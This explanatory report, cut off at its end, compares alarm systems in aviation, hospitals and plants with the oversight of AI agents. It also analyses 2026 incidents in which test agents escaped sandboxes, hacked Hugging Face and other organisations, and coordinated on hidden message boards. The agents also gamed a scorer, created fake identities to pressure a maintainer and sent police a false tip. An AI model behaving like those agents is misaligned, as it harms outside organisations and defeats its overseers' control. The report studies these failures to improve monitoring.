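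These studies are good evidence that false alarms do not always lead people to neglect true ones, but weaker evidence that neglect never happens in air traffic control. Serious errors are so rare that a few hundred alerts would probably not include one that a controller wrongly ignored. Also, the aviation agency had asked for the 2007 study after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers complied less with alerts about conflicts that were hard to visualise, even though they depended more on those alerts to find the conflicts.

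The results may not apply where nearly every alert is false. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) examines 315 conflict alerts recorded over 11 months in upper airspace over Western Africa. It warns that controllers who hear frequent false alerts may start to ignore them, particularly if other alarms use the same sound.

The engineer who oversees an agent is also in a weaker position than these controllers. The controllers follow each aircraft from the moment it enters their airspace, so they have usually assessed the situation themselves before the software raises an alarm. If the engineer has not been following the agent, she learns of the problem only when the alarm goes off, and she has to work out what is happening from the beginning.

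### Too many true alarms

True alarms can also overwhelm people. On March 28, 1979, a pump failure at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shut down the reactor. A relief valve opened as it should but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed.

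More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the Three Mile Island accident, according to *The Need for Change* (1979), the presidential commission's report. Many correctly reported some consequence of the same failure, but the operators could not silence the unimportant ones to find those that mattered. The printer that listed the alarms fell more than two hours behind. One operator told the commission that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. The commission also blamed poor training, confusing procedures and the misleading light for the accident, but the flood of alarms gave the operators little help in working out that the valve was open.

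Engineers call it an alarm flood when alarms arrive faster than operators can deal with them. This can happen even when nearly all the alarms are true, because each one takes time to handle. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion in 1994, or about one every two and a half seconds.

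In 1999, an industrial users' association published *Alarm Systems*, a guide known as EEMUA 191, which recommends limits on how many alarms one operator should receive. The International Society of Automation followed with a standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009. In normal running, an average of about one alarm every ten minutes is likely to be acceptable, and an operator can manage about two at most. ISA-18.2 defines a flood as ten or more alarms in ten minutes. According to EEMUA 191, operators will probably stop using the alarm system if they receive more than 100 alarms in ten minutes after a major upset.

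By these limits, a nurse in San Francisco who looked after two patients had more alarms than she could manage. At 187 audible alarms per bed per day, she would have heard about 16 an hour, while the maximum for a plant operator is about 12. The comparison is rough, because a plant operator may need longer than a nurse to deal with each alarm.

The standard also defines an alarm as a signal of an abnormal condition that requires a timely response. If the operator has nothing to do, the designers should record the event somewhere else. Most of the true ventricular tachycardia alarms in the hospital and many of the conflict alerts in air traffic control would not meet this definition. A plant can meet the limits by switching off alarms that operators occasionally need, so the number of alarms alone does not show whether a system has improved.

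AI agents could also cause floods of alerts, since one misunderstood instruction can lead to thousands of similar actions. Suppose the monitor sends the engineer ten alerts at once, one for each folder being deleted, and the folder of customer records comes last. At two and a half minutes per alert, she would not get to it for 22 and a half minutes, and by then the storage system would have erased the files. A single alert covering all ten deletions would warn her in time if it listed the customer records first.

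## Which warning systems do give enough time, and why?

Airline pilots have two alarms that avoid most of these problems. One warns them that they are about to fly into the ground, and the other that they are about to hit another aircraft. Each calls for a single manoeuvre and usually leaves enough time for it, though often less than a minute.

### Flying a sound aircraft into a hill

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground or the sea without realising how close they are to it, which investigators call controlled flight into terrain. It often resembles one of Reason's mistakes, since the aircraft goes where the pilots steer it. Airbus' *Safety Innovation #3* (2022) lists it among the three main kinds of serious accident in the early years of commercial aviation. According to Honeywell's *Don Bateman's brainchild still saving lives after 50 years*, it was the leading cause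 of fatal aircraft accidents in the US in the late 1960s, when the engineer Don Bateman conceived the ground proximity warning system. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made the system compulsory for airlines in 1974.

Bateman's first system relied on a radio altimeter, which measures the distance to whatever is directly below the aircraft. An alarm sounded if that distance was shrinking too fast. Suppose an aircraft is flying level at 240 knots, or about 405 feet a second, 1,500 feet above a valley floor, toward a mountainside that rises one foot for every two feet forward. The altimeter reading doesn't change until the aircraft passes the foot of the slope, when it is 3,000 feet, or 7.4 seconds, from hitting the mountain. As Uniting Aviation's *Aviation Safety* explains, the system could not warn pilots early enough when the ground rose sharply. It also gave nuisance alarms, because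 a safe approach over a ridge can produce much the same readings as a dangerous one.

In the 1990s, Bateman's team added a map. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the enhanced system compares the aircraft's position with a nearly worldwide database of terrain and obstacles and projects the flight path across it. It typically gives a first alert about a minute before impact and a warning to pull up about half a minute before. At 240 knots, an aircraft covers four nautical miles in a minute, so the alert would sound while it was still over the valley. A pilot who helped test the system told Aviation Week that Bateman hired college students to search German maps from the First World War for terrain data, before the US government gave him access to its own. In 2000, the FAA required the enhanced system on turbine-powered aircraft with six or more passenger seats and gave owners of existing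 aircraft until 2005 to install it.

Honeywell (2014) credits its enhanced system with reducing these accidents from about one in every three million flights to fewer than one in 20 million. Uniting Aviation reports a sevenfold fall since 1998 and says that aircraft with some form of terrain warning now make almost 99% of flights. The two figures agree, but neither isolates the alarm's effect from that of other changes. Over the same decades, air traffic controllers got their own alert for aircraft flying too low, and satellite navigation gave crews a more exact position. Airlines replaced many stepped approaches with steady descents and trained crew members to challenge one another. Other kinds of airline accident also became rarer. The alarm probably accounts for much of the improvement, since it gives crews the one fact they are missing, but its share can't be determined from the accident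 rate.

Pilots also have to respond quickly. In *Assessment of pilot response*, IATA, the airlines' trade association, instructs crews flying at night or in cloud to begin the escape procedure immediately, without first diagnosing the alert. Darby (2012), in *À la Mode*, reports that pilots most often respond within two seconds, whichever of the system's alerts they hear. But IATA reviewed 51 accidents and incidents and found that pilots had not responded adequately to a terrain warning in 47% of them. Such a sample contains more failures than ordinary flying does, but it shows that pilots do not always respond adequately, even to a clear order.

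Manufacturers have therefore worked on systems that would fly the escape manoeuvre automatically. Bateman said in a Flight Safety Foundation article (2008) that false activations would have to be extremely rare, and that the systems would take over only well after the warnings. Some US fighter aircraft now have a system that pulls up if the pilot does not.

### Counting down to the closest approach

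Controllers normally keep aircraft apart. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a last resort for when they fail, and it needs no equipment on the ground. According to the FAA's booklet on TCAS, work on such systems began after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Designs from the late 1960s and early 1970s passed staged tests, but the agency and the airlines concluded that in busy airspace these systems would give so many unnecessary alarms that crews would stop believing them. After another collision, at Cerritos, California, in 1986, Congress required TCAS in US airspace on every passenger aircraft with more than 30 seats by the end of 1993.

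Airliners carry transponders, radios that reply to a signal with information such as the aircraft's altitude. TCAS sends signals to the transponders nearby and calculates from the replies how far away each aircraft is and how fast it is approaching. It then estimates the time to the closest approach:

time in seconds = 3,600 × distance in nautical miles / closing speed in knots

Two airliners flying head-on at 460 knots each are closing at 920 knots, so they have 48 seconds left when they are 12.3 nautical miles apart and 35 seconds at 8.9 miles. TCAS calculates both this time and the time until they reach the same altitude, and it normally issues an alert only if both are below a threshold. Two aircraft drifting together slowly could get dangerously close before the calculated time became short, so TCAS also uses fixed minimum distances.

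| Altitude | Advisory | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 feet above ground | 20 s | None |
| 1,000 to 2,350 feet above ground | 25 s | 15 s |
| 2,350 to 5,000 feet | 30 s | 20 s |
| 5,000 to 10,000 feet | 40 s | 25 s |
| 10,000 to 20,000 feet | 45 s | 30 s |
| Above 20,000 feet | 48 s | 35 s |

Longer thresholds would cause more unnecessary alerts, particularly near airports, where aircraft routinely fly close together.

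At the advisory, a voice says "traffic, traffic". The pilots look for the other aircraft and prepare to act, but they must not change course because of the advisory alone. If the danger persists, TCAS issues an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". The software models both options and chooses one that keeps the aircraft far enough apart, preferably without either crossing the other's altitude. If both aircraft have TCAS, the first to select a direction sends a message that limits the other to the opposite direction. If they select the same direction at the same time, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice.

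The designers allow the pilots five seconds to start the manoeuvre and expect them to climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute. In the head-on example, each aircraft can then move about 700 feet vertically before their paths cross. The aircraft pass about 1,400 feet apart if both crews comply, and about 700 feet apart if only one does. The software's target at that altitude is at least 600 feet.

These pilots can respond in time with 35 seconds of warning, whereas the slow engineer in the deletion example failed with 525. The pilots spend almost none of their 35 seconds working out what is wrong or deciding what to do, because the instruction specifies the manoeuvre and they are trained to carry it out. Obeying a false alarm also has minor consequences, since the aircraft typically moves only 300 to 500 feet from its assigned altitude.

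The FAA's safety studies estimated that TCAS would cut near mid-air collisions by more than 90%, although it would also cause a few. That estimate assumes that pilots respond as the designers expect.

### When the alarm and the controller disagree

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were on crossing routes at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. The times below come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

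| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 128 | A conflict alert sounds at the Karlsruhe control centre, where controllers then try to phone Zurich |
| 50 | Both crews hear "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The Zurich controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 32 | A conflict alert sounds in Zurich, but nobody notices it |
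| 29 | The controller repeats his order, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, near Überlingen |

All 71 people on the two planes died. In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official duty on that flight pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the crew kept descending. The Boeing's crew had started to descend about two seconds after receiving a TCAS instruction to do so.

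Either warning alone would probably have been enough. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, simulated the encounter and found that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS accurately. BFU concluded that the controller's order, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not also instructed the Boeing to descend. The controller did not know about the TCAS instructions when he gave the order.

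The controller was working alone at two screens while his colleague rested, a night-shift habit that managers had tolerated for years. A delayed flight to another airport took up most of his attention. Technicians had disconnected the main phone lines for maintenance, so the Karlsruhe controllers could not reach him in time to help. The maintenance had also disabled the visual conflict alert on his screen. He did not know this, and nothing on the screen indicated it, so he could have taken the lack of an alert to mean there was no conflict.

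The Tupolev's crew had no clear rule for choosing between the controller's order and the TCAS order. BFU found that the international regulations, national procedures and manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* notes that a TCAS pilot's guide described the system as a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a crew could take to mean that the controller had priority. According to Albright's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (2012), US rules already directed pilots to follow TCAS.

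Three months after the collision, BFU recommended that pilots follow a TCAS instruction whatever a controller says, unless doing so would be too dangerous. MiGFlug reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, gave TCAS priority over the controller in November 2003. This is sensible for the last half-minute, even though a controller usually knows more about the traffic, because TCAS coordinates the two aircraft and the controller may be talking to only one.

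The rule could have come earlier. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people nearly collided when a trainee controller's order conflicted with TCAS, but Japan did not publish its report until eleven days after Überlingen. Engineers had already developed a software change that would have reversed the TCAS instructions during the Überlingen encounter. Eurocontrol concluded that this would have kept the aircraft apart if the Boeing's crew had obeyed. A new TCAS standard with additional reversals of this kind was approved in 2008.

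### Could an AI agent have an alarm like these?

Both alarms depend on five conditions: the harm is defined, instruments can measure the relevant state, a model reliably predicts the next minute, people have rehearsed the response, and someone investigates each failure. Companies could deliberately create some of these conditions for AI agents.

Engineers could define the harm exactly, because an aircraft must not touch the ground except where it is landing and must not come too close to another aircraft. A company can define some harms by agents just as exactly, such as deleting anything in the customer folder or making a payment above a set limit. It can then go beyond warnings and deny the agent permission to do those things. With such bounded permissions, the engineer in the deletion example would not have had to catch the mistake. But much of the harm agents can do depends on what someone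 wanted, so deleting a year-old file could be routine in one company and disastrous in another.

TCAS detects other aircraft through their transponders, so it gives no protection against an aircraft without a working one. The terrain alarm usually relies on satellite navigation, and IATA (2025) asks pilots to report any interference with the satellite signal promptly. Aviation authorities require transponders, and a company could similarly require every command from an AI agent to pass through a single gateway that records it before it runs. A monitor would then have an exact account of what the agent is doing. But often nobody has recorded whether a customer still needs a file or whether a colleague approved its deletion. Companies could record some facts of this kind, such as who owns each folder, but they would have to keep the records as current as the terrain alarm's map.

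The largest gap is in predicting the next minute, because an agent's recent actions are a much weaker guide to what comes next than an aircraft's are. Designers can make the agent's actions more gradual, though whether anyone can predict the harm from the command itself is a separate question. Suppose the agent has to submit a list of the folders it means to clear, as an airline files a flight plan, and the storage system lets it delete only 100 files a minute. If the customer records come after 4,000 other files, a monitor can warn the engineer 40 minutes before the agent reaches them. This would slow the work, and speed is one reason companies use agents. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be divided, but the system can hold the message for a few minutes.

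Pausing the agent first and investigating afterwards could give an overseer a response as simple as "climb". If the slow engineer in the deletion example had first pressed a pause button that also stopped the storage system from erasing files permanently, she could have taken as long as she liked to try to reach her colleague. But an agent that stops halfway through moving a database might leave neither copy usable, so designers would need to divide its work into steps that are safe to stop between. Overseers would also need practice. The FAA recommends simulator training for TCAS partly because some pilots rarely receive an instruction in ordinary flying.

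The Überlingen collision suggests that a company should also decide in advance whose order an agent follows when orders conflict. An agent may take instructions from several people and from other agents, and one of them might tell it to continue just after a monitor has stopped it. The company could prevent this conflict with a rule that the agent stays stopped until a named overseer releases it. The overseer also needs a visible signal when the monitor is switched off. The Zurich controller had no such signal for his conflict alert.

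Investigation has repeatedly improved TCAS. In 1982, Piedmont Airlines flew a prototype for about 900 hours with the displays hidden from the pilots, so that engineers could study its alerts before anyone acted on them. Investigators later found that some pilots who heard "adjust vertical speed, adjust" sped up their climb or descent when they should have slowed it, so the 2008 standard replaced the phrase with "level off, level off". A company can likewise run a monitor silently before connecting it to an overseer, and can correct a faulty permission or a confusing alert much faster than aviation changed TCAS. These corrections also remain useful after the company changes models.

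Other companies can learn from an agent's failure only if somebody publishes an account of it, as the BFU, Germany's air accident investigator, did with its report on the Überlingen mid-air collision. Somebody also has to know that a failure happened. When two aircraft collide, investigators start work within hours, but nobody will investigate a silent defect that the overseer missed.

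## What warnings came before the AI agent incidents of 2026?

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published accounts of AI agents that had interfered with real organisations, mostly during tests. The accounts give enough dates to work out who could have known something was wrong and how much time they had.

In the most serious case, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. Both worked as agents inside a sandbox that was meant to have no route to the internet. In July, some of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They took credentials, some internal data and four private collections of code, according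 to OpenAI's August 26 technical report.

OpenAI asked two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' messages and reasoning. The organisations counted about 700 agents in the attack. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting answers they had got by cheating.

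### Six weeks of signals

An agent first obtained confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on July 11. This is the point of no return, because Hugging Face could later replace stolen passwords but could not take back data that had already leaked. The last column shows time relative to that moment.

| Date | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
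| About May 26 | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI reports no action | About six weeks |
| June 27 | A security tool flags an agent scanning the network; responders trace it to ExploitGym and find the message board | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop | Two weeks |
| July 5 | An alert follows the failure of a software server; responders find that someone has taken administrator control of it | Take the server offline, rebuild it and block the known flaws; hacking tests resume on July 7 | Five days |
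| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses a security incident | Ask the next day, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data is affected | Five days too late |
| July 19 | A security tool flags unusual use of internal accounts | Start stopping the tests five and a half hours later | Eight days too late |
| July 20 | Responders find Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Contact Hugging Face and make the connection | Nine days too late |

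One team at OpenAI knew about the agents' internet access by late May, but OpenAI does not say which team it was or whom it told. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, write that the company knew by then. But by OpenAI's account, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were still unaware of the message board in early July, when responders were repairing the server the agents had used for it.

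On June 27, most of the steps from cue to intervention worked. The tool detected the scan and alerted people, who traced it to the right test. They understood that the agents were passing one another messages and using the server to move through the network. But they decided to let the run continue, and OpenAI does not give their reasons.

The response on July 5 was much stronger. Responders shut the server down, revoked the agents' credentials and told its developer about the flaw. The repair held at first, and three attempts to reach outside addresses on July 6 failed. But at 00:06 UTC on July 8, within about a day of the restart, agents reached the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. Responders had treated the problem as a software flaw and fixed it, but the research model's agents had probably learned to look for message boards and routes to the internet,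 because the model's training had overlapped with the weeks when the old ones were available.

For the same reason, stopping a single run on June 27 probably would not have protected Hugging Face. OpenAI would have had to keep these models away from such tests until it understood what the models were doing. Two weeks might have been enough time to decide that, but only if someone with the authority to do so had heard the news.

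Between July 8 and July 13, while the agents got out and broke in, no alert led anyone to stop the tests. OpenAI had monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions, but it had mainly used them on its internal coding agents and was not running them on these evaluations. It also ran the tests without the filters that block hacking in its products, because they would have hidden what the models could do. The journalist Harry Booth, quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, wrote that models under evaluation ran on a separate system "not monitored by default".

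The tools that did raise alerts monitor networks and servers, so they can detect a strange connection but not the reason for it. The agents were writing those reasons down. METR and Redwood counted 70,000 messages on the board. The agents tried to hide their cheating from the automatic scorer, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to hide it from human reviewers, and none of the attempts it saw altered the logs its monitors would have read. OpenAI has since estimated that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

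The alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the tests was about an attack on OpenAI's own systems, not on Hugging Face. A security tool detected the agents' attack at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for that tool's sensors. OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face only the next day, when it found that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials during its own investigation.

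### The other disclosures

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took 19 separate actions targeting real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

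On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The team running the exercise started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and all the runs had ended within an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But the agents' behaviour had begun on July 25, and AISI acknowledges that it had no monitoring built to watch the exercise as it ran. In several cases, it says, only human vigilance stopped the agent from succeeding. For example, the maintainer's ordinary caution protected the software project.

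Anthropic had no alert about its own incidents. On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its breach, Anthropic started searching the records of its own hacking tests for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. The test instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open.

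In the incident Anthropic considers most serious, four runs extracted credentials from a real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach by the time it published had not noticed anything.

The three models also responded differently to the evidence they found that something was wrong. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised in its written reasoning that it had reached a real system, but carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. The newest, an unreleased research model, concluded that its target was real and stopped, but it had already broken in. Anthropic cautions that these were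 isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison. They suggest that an agent can sometimes recognise that its actions are harmful and stop, but not yet reliably.

Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts and found a fourth incident of this kind, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Then, on October 9, it disclosed milder behaviour from tests and internal use. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that this included running commands on other people's servers, submitting real forms and getting round limits on access to data. According to a White House statement, the discovery came in late September.

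Some of these cases look more like mistakes than attacks. According to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to fill in a form but not submit it. It pressed the submit button because it expected a confirmation page, but none appeared. The same model sent Philadelphia police an invented sighting in an unsolved murder case. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached an investigator. ITmedia reports that Anthropic has cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has checked its safeguards, though Ghaffary describes a narrower restriction.

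| Case | First sign | First alert | Human decision | Time to stop | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Late May, seen by an internal team | June 27 | Let the run continue; restart tests on July 7 after repairs | 22 days from the first alert | Agents took credentials, internal data and private code |
| AISI's hacking exercise | July 25, in the agents' activity | July 28 | End every run | Within an hour of the alert | None found |
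| Anthropic, disclosed July 30 | April, in transcripts | None | Stop all hacking tests on July 23 | About three months from the earliest incident | Agents broke into three organisations' systems |
| Anthropic, disclosed October 9 | In transcripts, dates not published | None | Cut internet access for evaluations | The activity had ended before Anthropic found it | "Minimal", by Anthropic's account |

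### Where the warnings failed

A warning can fail because there is no signal, because nobody gets an alert about the signal, or because someone gets the alert and misjudges it. Otherwise, someone acts on the alert, though perhaps too late.

None of these cases clearly lacked a signal. In each one, investigators could reconstruct what the agents had done from records, which often included the agents' written reasoning. People who oversee other people seldom have a record of their reasoning. A nurse who gives the wrong medicine, for example, leaves no transcript of her thoughts. But if an agent did harm without leaving a trace, the harm would probably not be discovered or reported.

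Most of the harm happened while there were signals that nobody was alerted to. Anthropic's transcripts recorded break-ins for about three months before anyone searched them, and OpenAI's agents discussed their plans for days. At AISI, up to three days passed before a general security tool happened to flag the traffic. These failures are the easiest to fix, because the evidence already exists and a person or monitor only has to read it in time. The May observation at OpenAI differs in that people saw the signal, but it apparently went no further than their team.

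OpenAI's staff misjudged two alerts. On June 27 they underestimated what they had found, and on July 5 they took the alert seriously but misjudged its scope.

People stopped the agents after AISI's alert on July 28 and OpenAI's on July 19. AISI's team took under an hour, while OpenAI's responders took five and a half hours just to begin. The evidence probably explains part of the difference. AISI's team quickly found a malicious proposal on a public website, which is hard to mistake for a normal result, whereas OpenAI's responders had to work out that odd activity on internal accounts came from a hacking test. AISI's alert also came a week after OpenAI disclosed its breach, and it is easier to believe that an agent is attacking strangers when another one has just done it.

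### Getting used to agents that break out

Why would competent people leave agents running after finding them moving through a network they were not meant to explore? The sociologist Diane Vaughan asked a similar question about the space shuttle Challenger. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) traces how NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol judged the O-rings, the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. The original design did not allow for hot gas eroding the seals. When this happened on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers analysed the damage, concluded that there was still a margin of safety and accepted the risk. Later flights came back with more damage, which the engineers could compare with previous flights, and they accepted it each time.

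On the evening of January 27, 1986, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching the space shuttle Challenger the next day because freezing weather was forecast. NASA managers questioned their data, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance, in which a group gradually comes to treat as normal something its own standards once ruled out. She found that most of the people involved followed the procedures, not that reckless managers broke the rules. Each decision looked reasonable given the one before.

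OpenAI describes reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by a route its developers did not intend, as a constant problem that it patches as it finds new examples. When it reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that agents had probed their surroundings more and more as training went on. People who worked with these models had probably seen many strange attempts and no disaster. And an agent that scans a network during a test of hacking ability can look as if it is doing what the test requires.

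The fit is imperfect, though. Engineers at NASA and Thiokol reviewed the same seals, flight after flight, for more than four years. OpenAI's signals arrived over six weeks and seem to have reached different people, who could not get used to signals they hadn't heard about. Another of Vaughan's ideas, structural secrecy, may explain more. The way an organisation divides its work can keep information from the people who need it, without anyone meaning to conceal it. At OpenAI one team saw the message board in May and on-call staff found it in June, yet incident leaders did not know of it when the tests restarted in July.

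She also describes a culture of production, in which schedules shape what risks people consider reasonable. There is some evidence of this at OpenAI in a New York Times report of September 29, which the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus quotes in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026). Months before the breach, two employees had emailed executives to say they worried about inadequate monitoring of new models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response. The Times saw messages, but the employees spoke anonymously, and the quoted passage includes no reply from OpenAI.

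In this report's terms, those emails were a forecast rather than a warning, because they did not concern any particular run. They were still worth acting on, because monitoring the evaluations would have given OpenAI lead time it lacked, just as keeping deleted files longer would have given the slow engineer another month.

### Judging June 27 after July 11

Anyone reading about the June 27 alert today knows what happened two weeks later, and knowing an outcome makes it seem to have been more likely all along. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this effect, called hindsight bias, in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely various outcomes had been. People who did not know the result gave a British victory about a one-in-three chance, while those told that the British had won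 put it at more than half. In a further experiment, he asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and they still could not set it aside.

Hindsight can make the June 27 alert seem clearer than it was. The on-call staff knew that agents in a hacking test were scanning a network and leaving one another notes, but they did not know about Hugging Face. OpenAI has not published how many comparable alerts its staff received that spring, or how many turned out to be harmless. If there were a hundred and only this one mattered, an investigator working backwards from the breach would find it but might never see the other 99.

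Hindsight bias doesn't excuse everything, however. The staff had already established that agents were moving around in an environment meant to confine them, and they didn't need to predict an attack on a particular company to see a reason to stop the run. Stopping it would have meant some delay and lost computing time, which is little compared with the damage agents could do outside, so it made sense even on weak evidence. By July 5 the evidence was stronger than that. The two employees wrote their emails before anything had happened, so knowledge of the outcome cannot have influenced them, though it may have influenced which emails people later took to a newspaper.

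OpenAI gives a fairly mild account of the incident, calling it the product of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" in which persistent agents met impossible tasks and then influenced one another. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI says the safeguards on its products would have flagged much of the behaviour. It also argues that misbehaviour by agents doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents, which could explain why a security responder would see a software flaw and not a problem with the model. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the accompanying blog post that they "should have".

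Critics judge OpenAI more harshly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the company as having missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. Forlini judges the monitoring inadequate, and Mowshowitz calls it "a total lack of oversight". Constantin's (2026) headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, overstates what OpenAI said. An earlier response would not necessarily have prevented the breach, since OpenAI did respond on July 5, six days beforehand, and the agents got out again.

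The evidence favors the critics' view that such incidents are not rare. Within a few weeks, AISI and Anthropic had found their own agents attacking outsiders, and Axios reports that Meta has said the same of its models. AISI also found that errors in the instructions had made some of its agents' tasks look impossible. Persistent agents seem to be given broken tasks often. OpenAI is right that the settings were unusual, since it, AISI and Anthropic had all removed safeguards that customers' agents would have. But removing them made the tests more dangerous, which was a reason to watch the tests more closely than ordinary use.

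OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Its on-call staff seem to have previously presumed that they should carry on, and the new rule reverses that presumption. NASA's managers had made a similar one when they in effect asked Thiokol's engineers to prove that launching was unsafe.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the staff had grown used to agents breaking out or did not have the whole picture. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only July 7 to 13, so their review left out the observation in May, the decision on June 27 and the alert on July 5. The only public source for those three events is OpenAI's own account, and the on-call staff's reasons have not been published.

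## Can the harm of an AI agent's action be predicted before it runs?

OpenAI's responders learned about the Hugging Face attack from alerts about actions the agents had already taken. Checking an action before it runs means nobody has to rush to stop it in time to prevent irreversible harm, but the check has to predict the action's effects because none have happened yet.

One way to turn a prediction into a decision is to multiply the probability of each possible outcome by how bad it would be, then add up the results:

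expected harm of an action = Σ *P*(outcome) × *B*(outcome)

An action's expected harm is the sum of *P* × *B* over its possible outcomes, where *P* is the probability that the action leads to an outcome and *B* is how bad that outcome is. The check should stop the action if this sum is greater than the harm done by stopping to ask.

In practice, the check may lack information about the system's present state, such as what a folder contains, or it may have that information and still predict the action's effects wrongly. These two obstacles resemble the ignorance and error in Merton's analysis of unforeseen consequences. How bad an outcome is also depends on what the user authorised. Deleting a customer's records does serious harm if she still needs them, but it is the right action if she has asked the company to erase them.

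### One command, two folders

Suppose the agent in the deletion example issues a command to delete every file in the current folder that nobody has opened for a year, and that interrupting the engineer once does one unit of harm. If the folder holds temporary exports, there is a 2% chance that somebody still wants one of the files, and having to replace it would do 5 units of harm. The expected harm is 0.1 units, less than that of an interruption, so the command should run. If the folder holds customer records, there is a 40% chance of losing live records, which would do 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 400 units, so the check should stop the command.

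Suppose the check receives the command but not the folder's name, and 19 out of 20 such commands run in the temporary folder. The expected harm is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 400, or about 20 units, so the check should stop the command every time, even though 19 of every 20 stops will be unnecessary. If it could look up the folder's name, it could avoid those false alarms and still protect the customer records.

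*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real example of this problem. Programmers type `make clean` to run whatever clean-up instructions a project contains. The command deletes temporary files in one project and the source code and its history in another, so a check that reads only the command can't distinguish the two cases.

An agent working in an office may not know who is allowed to see a document. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to share everything in the onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the three files is a "Team Reference Sheet" with pay guidance, which the human resources department has put there temporarily. The engineer must not see it, but nothing visible to the agent shows this.

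Wu and Gong tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 60 risky cases, and each model broke company policy in 54 to 59 of them. The models had instructions to be fast and not to ask unnecessary questions, which probably made the results worse. When Wu and Gong added general policy rules to the instructions, violations fell from 95% to 41% of risky cases. The models then had the rules but still could not look up which files were restricted.

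### Harmless steps, harmful sequence

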